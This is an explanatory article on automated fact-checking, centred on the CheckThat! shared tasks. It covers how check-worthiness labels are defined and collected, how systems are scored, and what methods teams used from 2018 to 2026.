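# Automated check-worthiness ranking and fake-news detection: how the tasks are defined and whether they curb false claims

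## The fact-checking pipeline and the case for automating it

Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of the work of fact-checkers, the journalists and researchers who investigate public statements and publish a judgement on whether they are true. The software may pick out statements worth checking, look for evidence, predict a verdict or, most recently, write up the result. Much of the research is done through CheckThat!, a yearly competition that began in 2018 at the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF), a meeting for people who build and test search and language software.

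Fact-checkers work in different ways. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowds to fight misinformation, describes the routines of several organisations. PolitiFact, which covers American politicians, checks early on whether the speaker offered any evidence. Researchers at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia contact experts in the field and occasionally the speaker. FactCheck.org publishes its conclusion without rating the statement on a fine-grained truth scale. All three have to trace a statement back to records or people who can settle it, and then explain the answer to readers.

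Few people fact-check for a living. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) for the Duke Reporters' Lab found 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7 per cent of the 141 responding organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3 per cent had cut staff during the year.

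*Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough figure for how many claims are worth checking. The CheckThat! organisers collected a week of Arabic tweets on each of fifteen topics and kept the 500 most popular per topic. Annotators judged 2,062 of the 7,500 tweets worth checking, or about 137 per topic. The organisers assumed that a user of the software would check at most 30 claims a week. Some of those 137 tweets must repeat each other, which reduces the real workload, but the sample also leaves out less popular tweets and every other subject people were arguing about that week.

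### One tweet through the pipeline

Suppose someone tweets about the fictional town of Aldmere: "Aldmere shut half its libraries last year and gave the money to the football club. Shameful." "Shameful" is an opinion, which no record can settle. The rest of the tweet makes two verifiable claims, meaning statements that someone could show to be true or false by consulting reliable sources.

The pipeline starts with check-worthiness, the judgement that a verifiable claim deserves a professional fact-checker's time. Software scores the tweet and ranks it with other tweets on the subject, and a fact-checker reads the list from the top. The definition that Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues used for their Arabic data assumed one main claim per tweet, but this tweet has two. A later CheckThat! task, claim normalisation, addresses this by rewriting a post as a clean statement, such as "Aldmere closed half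 of its public libraries in 2025."

Next, the fact-checker searches for an earlier fact-check of the claim. People recycle false claims in new wording, so a match can make a new investigation unnecessary, as *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of the field, points out. If the search turns up a two-year-old article about library closures in a neighbouring town, the fact-checker has to keep investigating, because the article covers a different claim despite the similar wording.

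Software then retrieves evidence, such as council minutes, a budget or a report in the local paper. Useful evidence is hard to find. In the 2020 Arabic exercise, annotators labelled 3,720 snippets from web pages that the organisers had collected, and only 95 contained useful evidence. Only one team entered, and on average less than 5% of its top ten results were useful.

Suppose the minutes show that Aldmere closed four of twelve branches, two of them for repairs, and that the savings went into the general budget. The fact-checker then gives a verdict, whose wording depends on the rating scale. The 2018 CheckThat! lab used true, half-true and false, while the 2025 task on numerical claims used true, false and conflicting. Finally, someone writes an article laying out the evidence for readers. The lab's pipeline did not include this step until 2026 (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, *The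 CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*).

Talk of "detecting fake news" tends to blur questions that are separate in the Aldmere tweet example. Whether a claim is worth checking depends on who would care and what harm it might do, and many true claims qualify. Of the 200 already fact-checked claims that Truong and Tian (2026) examined in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 46.5 per cent had been rated false, 44.0 per cent true and the rest mixed. The lab's organisers chose those claims, so the split is not an estimate for fact-checking in general, but it is a reason not to read a high check-worthiness score as a prediction that a claim is false.

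The council's records can show whether the claim is false, but not what its author knew or whether the author meant to deceive. Misinformation is the broad term for false or misleading content, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it with intent to deceive. Struß and colleagues present the CheckThat! Lab as a contribution to combating disinformation, but its data do not measure intent. The example on the lab's *Task 3* page concerns a doctored screenshot of an Indian news site. The entry lists the claim, who made it, the relevant dates, the evidence pages and a fact-checker's rating of "false", but not whether the people who shared the screenshot knew it was doctored.

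### How a shared task scores a system

CheckThat! is a series of shared tasks, in which the organisers give every team the same training set, a collection of examples with answers from which a model learns. They score every team's system on the same test set, whose answers they keep hidden. The answer that the organisers treat as correct is called the gold label. For check-worthiness, the gold label is a judgement by an annotator or a news organisation. That judgement can be mistaken, and a system that gives the right answer then loses points.

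In a hypothetical set of 100 tweets about Aldmere, the gold labels mark 20 as check-worthy. A system flags 25 tweets, including 15 of those 20.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the sought items that the system found: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67.

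F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A system that flags all 100 tweets has perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.60.

When a task has several classes, organisers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. In the example, the system left 75 tweets unflagged and was right about 70 of them, so the F1 for "not check-worthy" is 0.90 and the macro-F1 is 0.78. Plain accuracy would be 0.85, only slightly higher than the 0.80 scored by a system that never flags anything.

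### From debates to whole articles

In the first CheckThat! lab, teams ranked the sentences in a political debate or speech by how much each deserved checking. Thirty teams registered, and seven submitted systems for this ranking task (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018, *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification*). By 2025, the lab had 177 registrations and 83 active teams (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*). Its subject matter changed several times between those years.

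| Edition | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Check-worthiness in political debates and speeches; verdicts on claims |
| 2019 | Check-worthiness in debates and speeches; ranking web pages as evidence and using them for a verdict |
| 2020 | The four steps from check-worthiness to verdict, now on tweets; check-worthiness in debates as a separate task |
| 2021 | Check-worthiness; earlier fact-checks; fake-news detection on news articles |
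| 2022 | Steps of the pipeline again; a second year of fake-news detection |
| 2023 | Check-worthiness, with images as well as text; subjectivity, bias and factuality of news; finding authorities on a claim |
| 2024 | Check-worthiness; subjectivity; persuasion techniques; roles; authorities; resistance to adversarial edits |
| 2025 | Subjectivity; claim normalisation; numerical claims; scientific claims on social media |
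| 2026 | Sources of scientific claims; numerical and temporal claims; full fact-checking articles |

Check-worthiness was last a separate task at CheckThat! in 2024, when it was Task 1 (*HYBRINFOX at CheckThat! 2024*, 2024). The closest task in the 2025 edition was sorting sentences into subjective and objective. This is slightly odd, since Struß and colleagues still put check-worthiness at the start of the pipeline and write that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance to them.

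The 2026 tasks cover later steps in the pipeline. In the source-retrieval task, teams started from a post on X that mentions a scientific paper without linking to it, and had to find the paper among 10,000 candidates. A system earned 1 point for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for second place and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and nothing below that. The winning system, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), averaged 0.763 across English, German and French. It narrowed the pool in two rounds of similarity matching, then used a large language model to choose the paper that best supported the claim from the ten best candidates. The runner-up scored 0.758, according to the leaderboard in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). A system that ranked the right paper first three times in four and otherwise missed it would score 0.75. A fact-checker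 could use a system this accurate, but someone must still read the paper and decide whether the post reports it fairly.

Checking numerical claims looks much less settled. For each claim, teams received evidence and a set of reasoning traces, which are chains of argument written by a language model, each ending in a verdict. Teams ranked the traces by how well they led to the right verdict, then gave their own verdict. On the English test set, the system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reached a macro-F1 of 0.59, but an F1 of only 0.13 on claims whose gold label was "conflicting". It also put only 25 per cent of the useful traces in its top five, though even a perfect ranking can fall well short of 100 per cent on this measure. The training data had twenty traces per claim, and if twelve of them reach the right verdict, the top five can hold at most 42 per cent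 of those twelve.

In the article-writing task, teams received the claim, the fact-checker's verdict and the evidence, so their software only had to write the article. The score was the mean of four measures: how closely the article's content matched the professional's article, the precision of its citations, their recall, and the share of the supplied sources that it cited. The winning team scored 0.546 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.272, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026).

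Galat and Rizoiu came second, with a score of 0.484, without using a language model to write their articles. Their program copied a sentence from each source, put "According to" and the name of the website in front, and added the citation. These articles scored higher than the ones they had language models draft. Those models were small and tested on only a few dozen items, so the comparison doesn't show what the strongest current models can write. Galat and Rizoiu also acknowledge that their templates, despite the higher score, do not produce the prose that fact-checking journalism needs.

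Truong and Tian, who came third, ended their articles with a sentence citing the sources their software had set aside as empty or irrelevant. They say they added it for the automatic scorer and that it reflects no real engagement with those sources. Nearly all of their gain over the baseline came from the share of sources cited, which rose from 0.329 to 0.902. In earlier evaluations, Struß and colleagues had found that articles by language models were considerably worse than those by experts, above all in building a coherent argument from evidence.

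### The argument for automation

A leaderboard can record progress that no fact-checker would notice. Why, then, expect these systems to do any good? Researchers do not agree on what the systems are for. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023), an analysis of 100 papers, found that 22 per cent aimed to automate fact-checking with no human involved, 18 per cent to assist journalists or citizens who write fact-checks, and 4 per cent to moderate platforms automatically. Others stated their purpose only vaguely. But anyone who offers check-worthiness rankings or fake-news classifiers as a remedy for false claims relies on something like this chain:

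1. The gold labels capture what matters.
2. Models reproduce those labels on new content.
3. The models' output changes what fact-checkers or platforms do.
4. That change reduces the spread of false claims.

The process could fail on the Aldmere tweet at any of these points. Annotators may have marked the tweets that interested them rather than those likely to do harm. A model trained on presidential debates may not flag a tweet about a dispute over libraries. The tweet may reach the top of a list that nobody in the newsroom opens. Or a fact-checker may investigate it and publish a careful article three days after everyone in Aldmere has read the tweet and moved on.

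Shared tasks mainly test the premise that models reproduce the labels, and only on test data that the organisers collected in much the same way as the training data. High scores cannot make up for a failure elsewhere in the argument, because each premise depends on the ones before it. Automation can still be useful if the last premise fails. If a ranked list saves a four-person newsroom an hour of scrolling every morning, the newsroom has reason to keep it, whether or not fewer people end up believing the story about the libraries. This more modest case needs evidence of hours saved and checks completed, whereas showing that automation curbs false claims requires measuring what people go on to see and share.

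## What counts as check-worthy, and who decides

The first premise in the case for automation is that the gold labels capture what matters. This is hard to establish for check-worthiness because the term combines two questions, whether a sentence makes a claim that records could settle and whether that claim deserves a fact-checker's time. The answer to the second depends on what the person answering thinks is important. Definitions differ in how much weight they give each question. Wright (2022) points out in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that some researchers count any checkable assertion about the world, while others count only claims in which the public has an interest.

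Researchers get their labels in two ways. They ask people to judge each statement, or they look up which statements fact-checkers chose to check.

### Labels from coders and labels from newsrooms

ClaimBuster, a system from the University of Texas at Arlington, was the first built to find check-worthy claims, and its developers asked people. Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015), in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, sorted sentences from American presidential debates into three classes:

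- Non-factual sentences, such as opinions and many questions: "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- Unimportant factual sentences: "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant."
- Check-worthy factual sentences: "He voted against the first Gulf War."

What separates the last two classes is whether the general public would want to know if the sentence is true.

*A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes the finished dataset, which has 23,533 sentences from the general-election debates of 1960 to 2016. The team relied on 101 "top-quality" coders out of the 405 people who took part; 86 of the 101 were students and four were journalists. To test the coders, three experts first agreed on labels for 1,032 sentences, and the software included one of these in roughly every ten sentences a coder saw. A coder's score was the average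 over these test sentences, with −0.2 for each match with the experts, 2.5 for confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one, and 0.7 for any other mistake. Coders qualified if they labelled at least 50 sentences and kept a score of zero or below. Someone whose only mistakes were of the 2.5-point kind would therefore fail by making them on more than about 7 per cent of the test sentences. This is sensible quality control, but it also selects for people who judge importance as the three experts do.

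For debates, the CheckThat! organisers based their labels on fact-checkers' work. In 2018 Atanasova and colleagues used FactCheck.org's published analyses of debates and speeches from the 2016 campaign and after. If the fact-checkers had challenged a claim, the sentence containing it became a positive example. The organisers marked the whole sentence even if the fact-checkers had questioned only part of it, and they marked every repetition of a claim, since fact-checkers comment on a repeated claim only once. All other sentences became negative examples. This produced 282 positives among 8,946 English sentences, or about 3 per cent, whereas ClaimBuster's coders put 24 per cent of their sentences in the check-worthy class.

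The 2019 edition repeated the task. In 2020 Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues switched to PolitiFact's articles about 70 debates, speeches, interviews and town-hall meetings. Fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences were labelled check-worthy.

Each camp has criticised the other's labels. Arslan and colleagues object that copying one organisation's choices may also copy its selection bias. Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, point out that ClaimBuster's labels follow its developers' guidelines rather than the practice of a fact-checking site, and argue that a model trained on fact-checkers' own choices will fit those choices better. They are right, and such a model suits a newsroom that wants to find more claims like those it already checks, but it is less useful to anyone who suspects that newsrooms are overlooking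 other claims worth checking.

### Labels for tweets

Fact-checkers don't work through Twitter sentence by sentence as they do with a debate, so for tweets the organisers had to ask people. In 2020 the annotators of English tweets about COVID-19 answered five questions:

1. Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim?
2. To what extent does it appear to contain false information?
3. Will it affect or interest the general public?
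4. To what extent is it harmful to society, people, companies or products?
5. Should a professional fact-checker verify the claim?

A tweet counted as check-worthy if the answers to questions 1 and 5 were both yes. The other three answers, about falsity, interest and harm, had no direct effect on the label, so two people could agree on all three and still give the tweet opposite labels. The organisers included those questions to get annotators thinking before they reached question 5.

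One annotator first removed Arabic tweets that were off topic or made no factual claim. Two others rated the rest from 1 to 5 on public interest, on possible damage to the reputation of "an entity, country, etc.", and on whether journalists would want to cover the claim. They then answered yes or no to whether the tweet was check-worthy, and an expert settled disagreements. The Arabic scheme defines harm more narrowly than the English one. A tweet promoting a quack cure that injures people might score low because it damages nobody's reputation.

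The Spanish labels came from journalists at Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, who read tweets by well-known politicians. According to Nakov, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Identifying Relevant Claims*, three journalists judged each tweet independently and the majority decided. They considered the claim's topicality, the speaker's prominence and the claim's possible effect on the public. Systems scored lower on the Spanish data than on data in any other language that year, and the organisers left open whether the professional labelling was the reason.

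The 2022 edition also turned some of the auxiliary questions into separate tasks. Besides check-worthiness, teams could predict whether a tweet contained a verifiable claim, whether it was harmful to society, and whether policymakers should pay attention to it. The last question had nine possible answers (CheckThat! Lab, 2022), one for no and eight giving different reasons for yes, such as that the tweet blames the authorities, contains advice or discusses a cure. The list plainly comes from the pandemic. Nakov and colleagues call the verifiability question objective and say it proved easy to annotate. They also call the harm question objective, which is harder to accept.

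By 2024, the definition on CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1* page required participants to judge each item solely on its text. A system that sees only the text cannot consider the speaker's prominence, which is one of Newtral's criteria, or the surrounding conversation. Yet ClaimBuster's coders asked to see the preceding sentences about 14 per cent of the time, and a team including Bagchi (2017) argued from the 2016 debates that a model needs the context of the exchange.

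*MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual dataset, describes check-worthiness as a continuum but uses a yes/no label for consistency. A claim counts as check-worthy if it meets any of several criteria, including significance for public policy or safety, controversy, influence on opinion or behaviour, and a prominent source. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) keeps ClaimBuster's three classes but records the type of claim separately, so a prediction or a personal experience is labelled as one regardless of its importance.

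*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) prompts a language model to score statements between 0 and 1. The instructions define the score as the model's confidence that a statement is a check-worthy claim, but the six worked examples run from very high check-worthiness down to none, as if the score measured importance. The two measures can differ, because a model can be entirely confident that a claim only just deserves checking.

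### Three awkward tweets

The differences are clearer in borderline cases. Suppose three more tweets appear in Aldmere. A councillor writes that burglaries doubled last year, and they did, from 40 to 80. A resident writes that the families in the Mill Road hostel don't belong in the town. The mayor writes that she opened the flower show on Saturday, when she opened it on Sunday.

| Scheme | Burglaries doubled (true) | Hostel families don't belong (opinion) | Flower show on Saturday (false) |
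|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Check-worthy | Non-factual | Unimportant factual |
| Copying FactCheck.org | Positive only if its staff challenged the claim | Negative | Positive only if its staff challenged the claim |
| English tweets, 2020 | Probably positive | Negative at question 1 | Probably negative at question 5 |
| Arabic tweets, 2020 | Probably positive | Negative: no factual claim | Probably negative |
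| Newtral | Probably positive | Probably negative | Probably negative, though the mayor is prominent |
| Separate labels, 2022 | Verifiable, probably check-worthy | Harmful but not verifiable | Verifiable only |
| *MultiCW* | Positive | Negative | Positive if a mayor counts as a prominent source |
| Any checkable assertion | Positive | Negative | Positive |

The burglary figure shows how labels meant to measure check-worthiness can also depend on whether a claim is false. If FactCheck.org's staff look up a striking number, find it correct and move on, the sentence becomes a negative example. The 2020 English annotators also had to consider whether a tweet looked false before deciding whether it deserved checking. A model trained on either set of labels will partly learn to recognize dubious-sounding claims, even though the official definition of check-worthiness also covers true ones.

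The tweet about the hostel might do the most damage of the three, but every scheme that requires a factual claim excludes it. That is reasonable in a tool for fact-checkers, because the tweet gives them nothing to look up. A small change in wording could make it checkable, though. If the resident had written that hostel families jump the housing queue, fact-checkers could test that against the council's records. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) is about detecting check-worthy claims within hate speech.

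Hardly anyone would want the flower show claim near the top of a list of claims to check. Only the broadest definition clearly includes it, though *MultiCW*'s definition also does under a generous reading of who counts as prominent.

### How far people agree

ClaimBuster's team kept sending each sentence to new coders until more than half of those who had labelled it, including at least two top-quality coders, gave the same answer. In the end, 99 per cent of the sentences they labelled had a majority label, but that figure overstates how much the coders agreed, because with three classes to choose from, nearly every sentence eventually reaches a majority. One about Quemoy and Matsu, islands that Kennedy and Nixon argued over in 1960, took 14 responses. Coders could also skip sentences they found difficult, and about one sentence in five was skipped by at least one top-quality coder. The coders'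 most common mistake on the experts' test sentences was to call an unimportant claim check-worthy.

Gencheva and colleagues probably overstate how much coders disagreed when they write that ClaimBuster's early dataset had lost about 60 per cent of its sentences to lack of agreement. Hassan and colleagues did keep only sentences on which two top-quality coders agreed, 1,571 at the time, but they were still collecting labels and had covered only the debates of 2004, 2008 and 2012. The dataset that Gencheva and colleagues describe had about 8,000 sentences, just under 40 per cent of the 20,788 candidates, so much of the missing 60 per cent may not have been labelled yet. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017) reports that the ClaimBuster team had by then accepted 20,617 of the 20,788 by majority vote.

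Professional fact-checkers' selections overlap much less. Gencheva and colleagues collected the sentences that nine news and fact-checking organisations, including CNN, NPR, PolitiFact and *The New York Times*, had checked in the four general-election debates of 2016. Together the nine outlets selected 880 of the debates' 5,415 sentences. Of those, 492 were selected by only one outlet each, and one was selected by all nine.

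The researchers say the outlets disagreed because each followed its own editorial line and none was trying to be exhaustive. NPR also marked far more sentences than *The Washington Post*, 371 compared with 95. The counting method somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because when a politician repeats a claim and two outlets check it at different points in the debate, it is recorded as two sentences with one vote each.

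Even labels from the same source can be inconsistent. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020) found the statement "We are up 400,000 jobs" labelled check-worthy in one debate file and not check-worthy in another.

### Why an unchecked sentence is not a negative

A FactCheck.org verdict on a sentence is good evidence that somebody thought it worth checking. But the staff may skip a claim because it is trivial, because they checked it recently, or because they lack time. A dataset that copies newsroom choices labels all of these skipped claims "not check-worthy".

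*Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021) reports an "abundance of false negative examples" in the lab's PolitiFact labels. For the 2021 test set, the organisers went back through the debates with a search tool to look for sentences containing claims that fact-checkers had already verified. Sentences labelled check-worthy made up 5.6 per cent of that test set, against 1.0 per cent of the uncorrected training set. The two sets contain different debates, so the correction may not explain the whole gap, but teams were training on labels with far fewer positives than those used to score them.

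One technical response is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the checked sentences as positives and the rest as unknown. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, build on a method that needs two assumptions. The first is that annotators never mark an unworthy sentence. The second is that they mark worthy ones at random, at some constant rate *c*. It follows that, for a sentence *x*,

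p(marked | x) = c × p(worthy | x).

An ordinary classifier can learn the left-hand side, since the data show which sentences annotators marked. Call its output *f*. For sentences known to be worthy, *f* should come out near *c*, so averaging *f* over known positives in held-out data gives an estimate of *c*. The probability that an unmarked sentence is worthy after all is then

w = ((1 − c) / c) × (f / (1 − f)).

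Suppose fact-checkers mark a quarter of check-worthy sentences, so that *c* is 0.25, and the classifier gives an unmarked sentence a 0.20 chance of being marked. Then *w* is (0.75/0.25) × (0.20/0.80), or 0.75. A second classifier trains on the sentence twice, as a positive example with weight 0.75 and as a negative one with weight 0.25. Wright and Augenstein also estimate what share of all sentences should be positive, then convert the unmarked sentences with the highest *w* into full positives until they reach that share.

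They tested their version on three kinds of data. It raised F1 from 81.0 to 81.8 in finding Wikipedia sentences that need a citation, and from 65.0 to 66.6 in detecting rumours on Twitter. On political speeches, it lowered mean average precision, which is higher when positives are nearer the top of a ranked list, from 33.0 to 26.7 out of 100. The standard method without the conversion step scored 18.8.

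Wright and Augenstein attribute this to more subjective labels, and note that news outlets may be interested only in certain claims, such as those most likely to be false. In that case the second assumption fails, because the outlets are not sampling check-worthy claims at random and no single *c* describes what they leave out. The test labels may also be responsible, and the experiment cannot rule this out. They came from newsrooms too, with the same omissions, so a model that correctly found a claim the journalists had missed would be marked wrong.

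To see how much the labels had missed, two experts relabelled the 100 statements in each dataset that the models ranked highest. Of the political statements they judged check-worthy, only about a third had a positive label in the original data, compared with more than 80 per cent for Wikipedia and for Twitter. Some of this gap arose because the experts were looking for any checkable assertion, so they would have counted a remark like the mayor's about the flower show as a missed positive. Two sentences from one speech are clearer evidence that the labels missed positives. In the original data, a statement that new unemployment claims were near their lowest in almost half a century is labelled check-worthy, but a statement that the unemployment rate was the lowest in decades is not.

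### Does ranking need only rough agreement?

Gencheva and colleagues concluded from their nine outlets that it is more practical to rank sentences than to decide whether each one is check-worthy. A fact-checker reads the list from the top, so the most check-worthy claims have to come first, but nobody needs to agree on a cutoff. If outlets differ mainly in how many claims they have time to check, ranking avoids most of the disagreement.

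Their own counts can be used to test this. If all nine outlets had the same order of priority and merely stopped at different points, they would all have chosen every sentence in the shortest selection from each of the four debates, 80 sentences in total. They actually had one sentence in common. If each outlet had instead picked its usual number at random from the sentences containing factual claims, which were about a third of the total in ClaimBuster's data, three or more outlets would have agreed on about 95 sentences, and five or more on one or two. In fact, three or more agreed on 197, and five or more on 57.

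The outlets share some priorities but are far from agreeing on a common order. Each debate had about 14 sentences that at least five outlets picked, and beyond those their choices mostly differed. This overlap is fairly good news for a tool that shows a fact-checker a dozen sentences, and better than the single unanimous sentence suggests.

The usual labels capture that common core poorly. If the gold label is "at least one outlet checked it", a system gets no extra credit for ranking a sentence that eight outlets chose above one that a single outlet chose. If the label comes from FactCheck.org alone, a system is marked wrong for selecting a sentence that the other eight outlets all checked but FactCheck.org did not. Counting how many outlets chose each sentence would give a graded label, which would fit the argument for ranking much better.

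Ranking also doesn't help when people's disagreements run in a consistent direction. Random differences between annotators tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but if the annotators all overlook the same kinds of claims, those claims end up at the bottom of every list.

### Whose idea of harm

Most of the newer schemes include harm as a criterion, and it is the one where a shared blind spot seems most likely. Fact-checkers have no settled way of judging it. In interviews for *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), researchers found that fact-checkers' processes were still young and not standardised, and responded with a questionnaire for setting priorities. Before 2023, Snopes said it wrote about whatever most readers were asking about. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) observe in *Diverse, but Divisive* that such a rule can lead fact-checkers to neglect false claims that hurt a minority.

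Several studies show that judgements of harm vary with who is judging, although most of them are not about check-worthiness. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), crowd workers looked for misogynistic hate speech in tweets. In the first phase, right-leaning workers marked 41.5 per cent of tweets on average and left-leaning workers 28.9 per cent. Right-leaning workers also marked more tweets in the second phase. Men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' gender, education and political affiliation all predicted how harmful they judged prompts to AI systems to be. Political differences were larger among raters with experience of toxic behaviour online.

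These results make it likely that a different group of annotators would produce different labels wherever a scheme includes questions about harm, but they don't show how different the labels would be. The effects also depend on the material, since gender mattered in one study but made no significant difference to accuracy in the other.

Annotators for research datasets are often a narrow group. The five who worked on *When Hate Meets Facts* were all researchers in computing or linguistics, aged 26 to 45 and based in Europe. Two of them labelled check-worthiness in the part of the project that combined human judgement with a language model's.

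The study by Neumann and colleagues comes closest to addressing who decides. They asked American crowd workers and GPT-3.5 Turbo how likely each of 160 claims, all previously examined by fact-checkers, was to harm some demographic groups more than others. When told to answer as a man or as a woman, the model exaggerated the differences between the sexes on most topics, including health and science, where the researchers had expected little disagreement. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the model's ratings were about equally close to men's and women's on most topics. The clear exception was abortion, where the average squared gap between the model's ratings and women's was 2.16, compared with 0.86 for men's. A second wording of the prompt gave a similar result.

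The study is small, with 1,592 ratings from 27 people, and men supplied 69 per cent of the ratings. The significance tests also treat ratings by the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and current models may behave differently. Still, researchers now use language models to score check-worthiness, and even when the prompt mentions no group, the scores can match one group's views more closely than another's. Checking for this requires ratings from people, and Neumann and colleagues note that the model was supposed to save the work of collecting them.

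## Ranking claims: methods, measures and results

Check-worthiness labels may be worth reproducing even if they are imperfect. The second premise in the case for automation is that models can reproduce them on new content. CheckThat! published scores for this task from 2018 onwards, but they are easy to misread. The best official score was 0.13 in 2018, 0.81 on English tweets in 2020 and 0.22 on English tweets in 2021. The scores varied this much because the test data changed, especially in how many check-worthy items it contained, not because models became six times better and then much worse.

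### Scoring a ranked list

From 2018 to 2021 teams submitted ranked lists, and the lab mostly scored them by mean average precision (MAP). This builds on precision at k (P@k), the share of the first k items that are check-worthy:

P@k = (check-worthy items among the first k) ÷ k

Average precision (AP) adds up P@k at every rank that holds a check-worthy item and divides the sum by R, the number of check-worthy items in the whole list. In the definition that Atanasova and colleagues set out for the lab, δ(k) is 1 if the item at rank k is check-worthy and 0 if it isn't:

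AP = (1/R) × Σ P@k × δ(k)

MAP is the mean of AP over several lists, for instance one list per debate.

Suppose a system ranks ten tweets about Aldmere, and the three check-worthy ones land at ranks 1, 4 and 5. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, so average precision (AP) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70. If the tweet at rank 1 moves down two places, AP drops to 0.48, but if the one at rank 5 does, AP drops to 0.64. Mistakes near the top lower AP more, which suits a reader who starts there and may not read far down the list.

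P@k doesn't depend on the order of the first k items. In the example, P@5 is still 0.6 if the first tweet moves to rank 3. This doesn't matter if somebody is going to read all k items anyway. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues assumed a limit of 30 checks a week, so they made P@30 the official measure for Arabic tweets in 2020. The winning system scored 0.70, or 21 check-worthy tweets in the first 30 on average. Sorting the tweets by likes and retweets scored 0.34 and putting the newest first scored 0.35, so the winning system's first 30 held about twice as many check-worthy tweets as either simple ordering.

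### From text to a score

To rank texts, a system first has to give each one a number. ClaimBuster began by describing a sentence as a long row of numbers. Some stood for words, with rare words counting for more than common ones. Others recorded parts of speech, sentiment and the names of people or places. A support vector machine (SVM) then learned a weight for each number, choosing the weights that left the widest gap between check-worthy sentences and the rest. The score of a new sentence is the weighted sum

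s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's describe the sentence, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. In the tweet about Aldmere's libraries, "half", a past-tense verb and a place name would probably raise the score, and "shameful" might lower it.

The lab's usual baseline was a simple model of this kind that used n-grams, meaning single words and short runs of words. It was hard to beat at first, and only one of the seven official entries in 2018 did so, scoring 0.133 against the baseline's 0.120. The winning team fed a small neural network with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The team also wrote rules to override the network when a sentence contained "thank you" or a question mark.

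A team from Copenhagen did better that year, scoring 0.181 with an unofficial entry, a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. The team's official entry, which combined this network with another method, scored 0.115. The team had chosen the combination because it did better in the team's own trials.

The Copenhagen team won in 2019 with a similar network and two additions, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab* (Elsayed, Nakov and colleagues, 2019). The team ran ClaimBuster over earlier debates and speeches by Trump and Clinton and used its scores as stand-in labels for extra training. It also used a ranking loss.

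A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. An ordinary classification loss compares the score of each sentence with that sentence's own label. Only 433 of the 16,421 training sentences in 2019 were check-worthy, so a model could reduce this loss a long way by giving nearly everything a low score, with little regard to order. A ranking loss compares two sentences with opposite labels. In its usual form it is

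loss = max(0, m − s₊ + s₋),

where s₊ is the score of the check-worthy sentence, s₋ is the score of the other one and m is the gap that training aims for. If m is 0.20 and the two sentences score 0.55 and 0.50, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the check-worthy sentence leads by 0.20. What matters is which sentence comes first, and the same is true of MAP.

A ranking loss makes sense for a ranking task, but the evidence that it helped the winning system is weak. The system scored 0.166 with the loss and 0.150 without it, and Elsayed and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the loss was important. The second-placed team's score changed more than that, from 0.160 to 0.182, just from training for 1,350 rounds instead of 1,500. The scores also seem to average only seven transcripts, because precision at rank 1 is always a multiple of one seventh.

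From 2020 most of the strongest entries were fine-tuned transformers. RoBERTa, the model behind the best English entry that year, works roughly like this:

1. Software splits the tweet into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers.
2. Layer after layer of the network adjusts each token's numbers in the light of the other tokens, so that "shut" in "shut half its libraries" ends up different from "shut" in "shut up".
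3. The system averages the numbers for all the tokens.
4. A final layer turns the average into a probability that the tweet is check-worthy.

RoBERTa's developers had pre-trained it to fill in missing words in a huge collection of text. The team from Accenture, a consulting company, only had to fine-tune it, which meant continuing the training on 672 labelled tweets. The 2021 winner for English tweets used BERTweet, a related model pre-trained on about 870 million tweets.

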